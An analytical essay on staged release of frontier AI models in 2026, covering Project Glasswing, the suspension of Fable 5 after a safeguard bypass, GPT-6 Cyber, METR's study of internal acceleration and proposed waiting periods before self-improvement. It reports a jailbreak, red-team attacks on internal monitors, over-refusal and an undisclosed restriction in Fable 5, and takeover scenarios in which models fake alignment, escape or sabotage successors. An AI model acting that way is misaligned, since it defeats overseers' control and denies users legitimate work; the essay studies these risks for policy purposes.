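In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to the public without better safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before other AI developers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the adaptation buffer was roughly that long.

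Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

But Glasswing was a narrow way to search for hidden abilities. Anthropic already knew that Mythos could find flaws and chose its partners to make use of that. The partners learned a great deal about their own software but probably much less about the model. They did find some other uses for it, such as helping a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But a browser company had little reason to test whether Mythos could do anything surprising in law or mathematics.

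Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The update gives these figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
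| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers preferred to hear about them immediately. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws had become much easier than verifying and repairing them. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The difference has since grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list of findings. By 2 November the list contained 37,966 suspected flaws of all severities, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

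Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrongly presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws by May. Anthropic's list appears to cover only its own search of open-source code. It probably misses some of those repairs too, since Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the list. The slow pace of repairs is still a problem.

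The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same eight weeks. Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If they did, much of this software may be safe thanks to people without Mythos, and withholding the model would have done little to keep these flaws from attackers. However, some duplicates may be repeated entries.

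The number of useful findings is also uncertain. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of those it has checked are real flaws. In October it started OSS Scanner, a service that leaves more of the checking to open-source maintainers who sign up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by November. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other 6 as low severity. One project is not enough to establish the rate for all of them, and Anthropic may count a harmless bug as real where curl's maintainers would not call it a security flaw. But when a volunteer spends a day on a finding that turns out not to matter, software becomes less safe, because the volunteer could have spent that day on something else.

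Outsiders have trouble checking how exceptional Mythos was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic follows the industry custom of keeping a flaw private for up to 90 days so that the software's owner can fix it. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This result supports the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but it doesn't show that a cheaper public model with a good scaffold would have missed the flaws the partners found.

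How much defenders achieved with the time depended largely on whether they controlled the code and had paid staff. Hackaday reported in an October column that Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, repaired more than 1,400 flaws in that month's update and credited AI for the volume. September's figure was nearly 1,000, about ten times what used to be normal for a month. Microsoft's customers then had to test and install all these repairs. Volunteer maintainers, meanwhile, had more reports than they could read.

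Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he thinks this undermines the company's warnings. It might, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had repaired them first. As with GPT-2, there was no unrestricted release to compare against.

### Fable 5, the public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the company sold one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also passed on requests that might be attempts to copy it by training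 another model on its answers.

Anthropic says the programs that sort these requests, called classifiers, are meant to block malware and sabotage altogether. They also block much legitimate security work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, until Anthropic has better ways to limit this work to people it trusts. They are meant to allow ordinary debugging and the repair of known flaws, but Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. The public could therefore look for new abilities in almost every subject except those where a discovery would be most dangerous.

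Fable 5 was available for three days. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. At least five other companies contacted the government, according to The Decoder. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone.

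Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

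Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The episode is weak evidence that public release is needed to discover abilities. Amazon found a fault in the safeguards, but by Anthropic's account the fault exposed no ability that other models lacked. Finding the fault also did not require many users. Amazon, a very large company, was already a partner in Glasswing, and Anthropic could have asked it to test Fable 5 before launch.

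However, Glasswing could not have revealed the fault by itself. The original partners had a different model, and Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards that Amazon got past. A developer that gives vetted partners a less restricted version learns what the model can do, but somebody still has to test the version that the public will get. Before launch, the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the public version. They found no universal jailbreak, and neither did Amazon. Anthropic had warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

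Wider release showed how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate use. Users complained that Fable 5 refused too much, and Anthropic later rewrote its biology rules to block fewer legitimate requests. It had deliberately made the original block very broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Users also objected to a restriction on AI research that Fable 5 applied without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

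The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily attackers can learn of them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but every security scanner can find it today.

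Holding a model back prevents harm only as long as attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. But people can disagree about what attackers have, and a developer gains commercially if it can argue that its rivals' models are just as dangerous as its own. Anthropic's tests of Amazon's report would be more convincing if a neutral body had published them.

### GPT-5.6 and its two-week preview

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI gave everyone access on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the model.

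*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time the preview began, GPT-5.6 Sol had found the beginnings of an attack in OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. There seems to be no public account of what the 20 companies discovered or which defences they improved, so the preview cannot be used as evidence that partial access reveals hidden abilities.

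Even if the companies used the model heavily, there were few of them. Suppose each sent 100,000 requests a day for 13 days, which makes 26 million in total. Requests from one company resemble one another because its staff do similar work. If the correlation between them is only 0.01, the formula for clustered observations gives

26,000,000 ÷ (1 + 1,299,999 × 0.01) ≈ 2,000

so the preview would carry about as much information as 2,000 independent requests. A million members of the public could have sent the same 26 million requests at 26 each. Even with a much higher correlation of 0.5 between one person's requests, theirs would be equivalent to about 1.9 million independent ones. The correlations are guesses, but they show why adding more kinds of user can matter more than letting the same companies use the model for longer.

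OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face two days after the public launch. There was no warning during the preview or the first days of public use, because the attack involved a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, which neither preview users nor the public had.

### GPT-6 Astra's reserved abilities

OpenAI began by restricting one of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. After the August pause over Astra's hacking skills, the company started to release the model on 3 September but blocked the most dangerous uses for ordinary customers. Approved security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the programme's two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for more sensitive research, which OpenAI introduced on 11 August.

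On 5 November OpenAI gave some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and test security flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the company's results. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. In a ten-day run on Linux, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. Each attack cost about $1,280 and would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

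GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working attacks with the same testing system. Sol had been public since July, although its safeguards would have stopped most customers from trying anything similar. The result suggests that a released model can have a large ability that ordinary users never see, because the safeguards block it and few people could afford to build the system that brings it out. OpenAI had trained the newer GPT-6 Cyber for this work, so its larger number doesn't reveal a hidden ability in Astra.

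Some discoveries depended on a specialist partner. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant. The model found two unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the devices that shut off power when something goes wrong. OpenAI changed its safeguards as a result. A small number of partners can find important things if one of them has test equipment that ordinary users lack, such as a mock power plant.

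OpenAI sent its 304 most critical Linux findings to the maintainers with suggested repairs and was still preparing others in November. Including the repairs avoids part of the problem with Glasswing's open-source reports, though somebody still has to check each one. During the ten-day search, other people repaired more than 100 flaws of the same type in Linux. Evidently defenders could find such flaws without GPT-6 Cyber, and attackers may be able to as well.

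The restrictions also affect people whom OpenAI has already vetted. On one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

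### Who gets to defend themselves

This complaint is part of a broader objection to restricted release. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government offices and make everyone else depend on them. The suspension of Fable 5 showed other countries that Washington could cut them off without warning. The Stimson Center also thinks restrictions distract from repairing software and strengthening infrastructure, and notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget. It argues that restrictions cannot work for long, citing an estimate that open models are only 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones.

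Anthropic's figures support part of this. The company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but it had invited only about 200 by June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI made a similar point during the GPT-5.6 preview, saying the government's process "keeps the best tools" from defenders and should not become permanent.

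Anthropic wrote in May that it was restricting access because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone then would have given access to every small hospital, but also to anyone who wanted to attack one. The hospitals could have done little with the model, because most of their software comes from suppliers and only the suppliers can repair it. That is a good reason to give suppliers access first. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on any one of most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people, so giving access to 200 organisations can protect a very large number of people.

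Defenders excluded from Glasswing also had other tools. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product based on the public model Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says these customers were faster than open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. This weakens the claim that excluded defenders were helpless. But it also suggests that companies with their own programmers could have used Mythos well, so the shortage of volunteers to fix open-source code was no reason to exclude them.

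The objection about power is harder to answer, because even a well-chosen list leaves a company or an official deciding who can protect themselves. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, has argued that since Mythos the United States has had an informal licensing system for AI without consistent rules. A White House official told Axios that companies need no permission to release a model, but a few weeks earlier the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the problem without giving attackers access.

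The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its objection is strongest against long restrictions, and most of those in 2026 were short. The public waited nine weeks for a model of Mythos's class and 13 days for GPT-5.6. The limits on hacking in Fable 5 and Astra have lasted longer. Whether these limits are justified depends on how soon attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere and whether defenders use the time to fix software.

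### Comparing the levels of access

The table compares five levels of access to a model whose abilities nobody fully knows. The developer hosts the model at every level except open weights. Internal use is listed first because developers normally start there, although some people want to require release before internal use.

| Level of access | Discovery | Adaptation | Misuse | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
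| Internal use only | Limited to what staff and their automated tests look for | Outsiders can prepare only if the developer warns them | Low, apart from theft, misuse by staff and accidents | The developer can stop at any time, unless someone steals the model |
| Vetted partners | Deep in the partners' fields and thin elsewhere | Partners can prepare early, and their customers benefit if they install the repairs | Low if the vetting and the partners' own security are good | The developer can end access, but partners keep what they have learned |
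| Public release with safeguards | Broad except in blocked subjects, and it also tests the safeguards | People get used to most abilities, but many defenders cannot use the blocked ones | Depends on how well the safeguards hold | The developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model within hours, but not the answers it has already given |
| Full public release | Broad in every subject, and the developer can study much of the use | All defenders can use every ability, but attackers get them on the same day | High if the model has dangerous abilities | As with safeguards, though attackers may have obtained more before a withdrawal |
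| Open weights | Broad and potentially deepest, because anyone can fine-tune the model, but the developer sees only what users publish | Defenders need nobody's permission and cannot lose access | Highest, because users can remove the safeguards and apply every later technique | None for copies that people have already downloaded |

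## Models used inside laboratories before the public sees them

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its staff usually keep using the model to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. They learn what it can do as they work, while everyone else knows only the less capable model the company last released.

An ability that only insiders know about is different from one that nobody has found. Suppose a withheld model has 100 notable abilities, of which staff have found 60 and the company has announced 10. The public is unaware of 90. Staff know about 50 of those, and the company could disclose them by publishing a list. The remaining 40 are a capability overhang, which the company can't announce because nobody has found them. Releasing the model would let outsiders see the 50 for themselves and start looking for the 40. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many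 of the abilities they don't know about are also unknown to the company.

Staff also find some kinds of ability much sooner than others. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that Anthropic does not need Claude to be good at animated videos or slide presentations in order to build Claude's successor. If the model is surprisingly good at either, Anthropic's staff may never notice.

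Heavy internal use does not solve this problem. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor's letter. By the letter's estimate, roughly a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. But one company's researchers and agents make similar requests, so the number of requests overstates how much of the model they explore, as it does for the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview.

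Within their own field, however, insiders can explore a model more deeply than customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Extra computing time is one way to elicit a model's capabilities, so some of the gap between insiders and customers would remain even if everyone had the same model.

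### The size of the gap

One measure of the gap is the time between a company's first use of a model and the day the public gets one as good. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. That was 15 weeks before the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5.

By the autumn Anthropic had several newer models that it had not released. The Indian Express lists three, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR made their existence public on 5 November, more than three months after Model 2 finished training. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

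The faster abilities improve, the more progress a gap of a given length contains. METR estimates that the abilities of Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A three-month gap would then contain as much progress as 5.7 months at the old rate, or between 4.5 and 8.4 months across the interval. Patel expects this effect to grow as AI speeds up research, so a company could get further ahead of the public without changing its release schedule.

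The only scores for unreleased models come from the companies. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cautions that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make them look better there than in Epoch AI's independent tests. Subtracting a public model's score on Epoch AI's index from an internal model's score on Anthropic's could therefore show a gap where none exists. For the same reason, converting a difference in points on Anthropic's index into months requires that index's own rate of growth.

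Achievements in mathematics give a rougher indication. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Her sources describe the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders learned about the proof because Anthropic chose to present it, but they have no comparable way to learn about an ability that a company would prefer not to mention.

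### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about unreleased models comes from METR, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, the amount of code the company produced, and its spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

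In return, Anthropic could black out anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that some of them depended on evidence readers could not see.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's index, on which the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the index's confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about how well the index measures ability.

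METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI helps mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

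Staff gave much higher estimates of the effect on their own work. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its employees. METR's own trial had shown that programmers could believe AI was helping while it slowed them down.

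The index could also be misleading. It covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work may have been slower, according to Scripps News. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

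The result shows how the gap between internal and public models can distort outsiders' view of AI progress. Once the unreleased models are included, it is no longer possible to argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both follow the subject closely, but neither had the internal data until the study.

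Outsiders had some warning from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, but 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval, so careful readers of the card would have been roughly right. Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have been further off. METR compared that version with the private one and other internal data, and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

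Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Releasing the models would have let users find out what Model 4 can do, but not the redacted details of which training methods produced it or how much of the work AI had done. Public release and outside review therefore provide different information, and a company can offer one without the other.

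A company could also publish regular measurements of how far it has automated its research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not show how much automation has taken place or whether human oversight can keep up. They propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If that share rose, outsiders could infer that machines were replacing researchers, and the company would not have to describe any particular model.

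Outside review depends on what the company lets reviewers see. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the access the companies have given but says it falls short of that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### The argument for delaying internal use as well

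Most rules for dangerous models take effect at release. In the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that release is the wrong point to intervene. The essay was written in mid-2026, while the public was waiting for Mythos and GPT-5.6. It recommends that developers delay public release only if they also slow down development and internal use.

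AI Futures Notes bases the argument on a simplified cycle:

1. A company uses a model internally for AI research and builds a more capable successor with it.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take control from humans and is able to, it does.
3. Otherwise the company uses the successor internally, and the cycle begins again.

A catastrophe that follows a model's release can begin earlier, inside the company, so testing the model just before release may be too late. Its goals depend on the earlier model that helped to build it, and the harm has already begun if that earlier model had bad goals or served only a few people. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. *AI 2027* argues that people need to intervene before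 that point, well before a descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030.

According to the essay, a company that hoped to keep a dangerous successor model inside the laboratory permanently would probably fail. A model capable of taking control might also be able to pass its safety tests by pretending to be aligned, or to outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to contain it. It might escape, or someone might steal it. Rivalry between companies or countries would also pressure the developer to release such a useful model.

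So far, the argument shows only that internal use needs safeguards. If a company uses a model internally from the first day, delaying public release by six months doesn't by itself make the model's influence on its successor any worse. The case that delay does harm depends on the essay's second claim, that a large gap between internal and public models is dangerous. The essay argues that such a gap leaves society less able to understand and respond to AI, concentrates power in the company, and deprives outside safety researchers of the best models to study and work with. It adds that full public release helps people understand what a model can do, and guesses that sharing the model with selected partners instead would miss most of these benefits.

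The essay describes misuse as a real downside of release, but describes the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos as quite low. It concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is probably bad in the long term. It also presents the best version of the opposing strategy, in which a company never releases its most advanced model and keeps a wide gap between that model and its public ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This strategy would be very expensive and require discipline. If the company later abandoned it, the public would face a large jump in capability, like the one that followed an irregular delay in the earlier toy model.

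The weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that delaying release leaves internal use unchanged. The essay concedes that a delay could be a first step towards slowing development, and says that people who support delays for that reason should admit it. Anthropic's decisions in November suggest that a company can delay releases and slow development at the same time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company stopped releasing new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic gave different reasons for the two decisions, so this is not evidence that one led to the other.

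### How release helps rivals

The essay calls faster AI research by other companies "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Rivals can use a newly released model to automate some of their research, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Either would make powerful AI arrive sooner and reduce the leading company's advantage. The essay guesses that the benefits of release are still greater, but gives no figures.

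METR's estimates allow a rough upper limit on the value of using the model for research. If AI raises a company's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, three months of its help are worth

3 × (2 − 1.2) = 2.4 months

of extra progress at the old rate. A rival would gain less than this from a new release, because it already has models of its own and the earlier public ones. Distillation would add to the gain. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without access to American releases suggests that it could add a lot.

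Even a small gain would matter to companies that are closely matched. Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead loses one month of it by releasing a model, it has less time to spend on safety before a competitor catches up.

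But a smaller lead also means less concentrated power, which the essay describes as a benefit of release. Helping rivals is a serious drawback if the leader would use its extra time to slow down and make its models safer, but outsiders have less reason to protect its lead if it would build a successor as fast as possible.

Developers could reduce the help to rivals by making public models refuse advanced AI research. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, and Patel suggests it as a way to stop foreign competitors from using a released model to build their own successors. But these refusals would also prevent the public from discovering how good the model is at AI research, which is what people most need to know about a model that its developer uses for that purpose. Blocking hacking similarly prevents the public from discovering how well a model can hack, but vetted security companies can still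 test that ability. For AI research, the outsiders best able to judge a model often work for competitors.

### Two proposals for a waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing AI. Freedom Bunker reports that he proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI. After training a model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next. He compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

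Two days later Patel supported the idea but proposed an amendment requiring the company to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The AI Futures essay had made a similar suggestion in a footnote, for models nearly or fully capable of automating AI research.

| | Anthropic's current rule | Amodei's proposed law | Patel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
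| Minimum wait before the model helps build a successor | 14 days | 60 to 90 days | 90 days |
| Start of the wait | End of training | End of training | Public release |
| Public access required | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's rule applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety work. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic could have started using its unreleased Model 2 for research on that model's successors between mid-July and mid-August, depending on when in July it finished the model. With a 90-day wait, it could not have done so until between 29 September and 29 October, when it was finishing, or had finished, Model 4. At that pace of development, a 90-day wait would keep a model from contributing much to its immediate successor.

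Patel's amendment would usually add more time, because a company needs to prepare a model for release. If that took six weeks, the total delay would be about 19 weeks from the end of training. The company could continue its research with its older public models, but the better the new model was, the more the delay would slow that work.

The two proposals would also produce different knowledge. Under Amodei's, the company and any evaluators it admits would study the model during the waiting period, with access to its weights and reasoning. Under Patel's, they could do the same while the public searched for things they had not thought of. Patel expects this to help developers improve alignment, alert governments and the public, and limit the concentration of power and the pressure to race.

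Ninety days of public use without incident would still be little evidence of how a model behaves when it does AI research. If the public sent the model 100 million queries a day, it would receive 9 billion in total. By the rule of three, a dangerous behaviour that never appeared would have a rate of at most about 1 in 3 billion, assuming that someone would have noticed every case. But that limit applies only to the kinds of requests the public made. It is almost no evidence of how the model would behave after a month of working on training code for its successor, especially if the public version refused such work. AdamYedidia makes the same objection. Patel's essay largely persuaded him, and he now regards the amendment as a big improvement on Amodei's proposal, but he is less convinced that a trouble-free public period shows a model is safe for building successors. He would prefer to stop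 frontier development altogether.

Patel's proposal also gives a company a new reason to release a model quickly, since time spent on safeguards would delay its research. He allows companies to take the time they need, but a company in a close race might do the minimum. It might also release a deliberately limited version so that its research could begin sooner. Patel would accept Fable's release as permission to use Mythos for research, although Fable had more safeguards. Lawmakers would have to decide how similar the public and internal versions must be, and whether a model that changes slightly every week ever counts as new.

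Outsiders alone cannot enforce either rule. They can check when a model was released, but only someone inside the company can see whether researchers used it too early. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on trusting the officials who would hold this power. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules in their own favour. The objection also applies to Patel's amendment, though public access would at least let people outside the company and the government judge the model.

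### Whether public safety is part of research safety

Patel argues that before a company can trust a model to build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve to make the model safe for the public. If that is true, a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for AI research, and nobody should accept a company's claim that it can use such a model only internally.

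A hypothetical model that always does what its user wants, never deceives anyone and refuses nothing is enough to refute the claim as Patel states it. In this example, thirty vetted researchers use the model in a secure building, and none of them asks how to make a virus. If the company released it to the public, somebody would ask, and the model would help. Resisting hostile users is a separate problem that the company has to solve for the public but can mostly avoid inside if it vets its staff and prevents theft.

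Patel says companies may stop releasing their best models because release requires work that slows down AI research, such as building classifiers to detect dangerous requests. This work would not be an extra burden if companies already had to do it before using a model for research.

A model used inside a laboratory to help build its successor could corrupt the training data or leave weaknesses in the software meant to contain later models. Ordinary customers have no access to either, so a company could make a model safe for customers by blocking dangerous subjects and still be unable to tell whether the model was sabotaging the company's research.

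The two sets of problems overlap. In both settings the company needs a model that is honest and stays within its instructions, and monitors that detect lapses. Patel argues that if monitors are too weak to catch a model helping with a biological weapon, the company could not trust them to catch rogue agents in a data centre. That seems reasonable as a warning, but the tasks differ. A request about a biological weapon usually has a recognisable subject, while sabotage may look like a routine code change. A monitor could therefore be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other.

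Outside tests have found weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal agents. METR's *Updates* describe two such tests, each lasting about three weeks. In the first, which METR reported in March 2026, a METR staff member attacked some of these systems at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, reported in October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. The tests support Patel's concern about internal use, but they also show that a company can have its internal safeguards tested without releasing the model.

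A narrower version of Patel's principle survives these objections, one that depends on why the company considers the model unsafe to release. A company that fears what hostile users would do with the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may reasonably use it internally while improving its safeguards. But restricting the model to internal use makes little sense if the company fears what the model itself would do, because research on successors gives it more influence than most customers would. A company that withholds a model should therefore have to explain which of these dangers it is worried about.

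AdamYedidia proposes that companies take the smaller risk of release before the larger risk of self-improvement. That order may be right for a model that can automate most AI research, but it could be wrong for a weaker research assistant. If the weaker model were also very good at designing viruses, releasing it might be far more dangerous than letting researchers use it to debug code. The proposal in the AI Futures footnote avoids this problem because it covers only models that can do most or all of the research themselves.

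### Models that some staff would never release

Some people inside the companies reject Patel's condition because they doubt that the public should ever get certain models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

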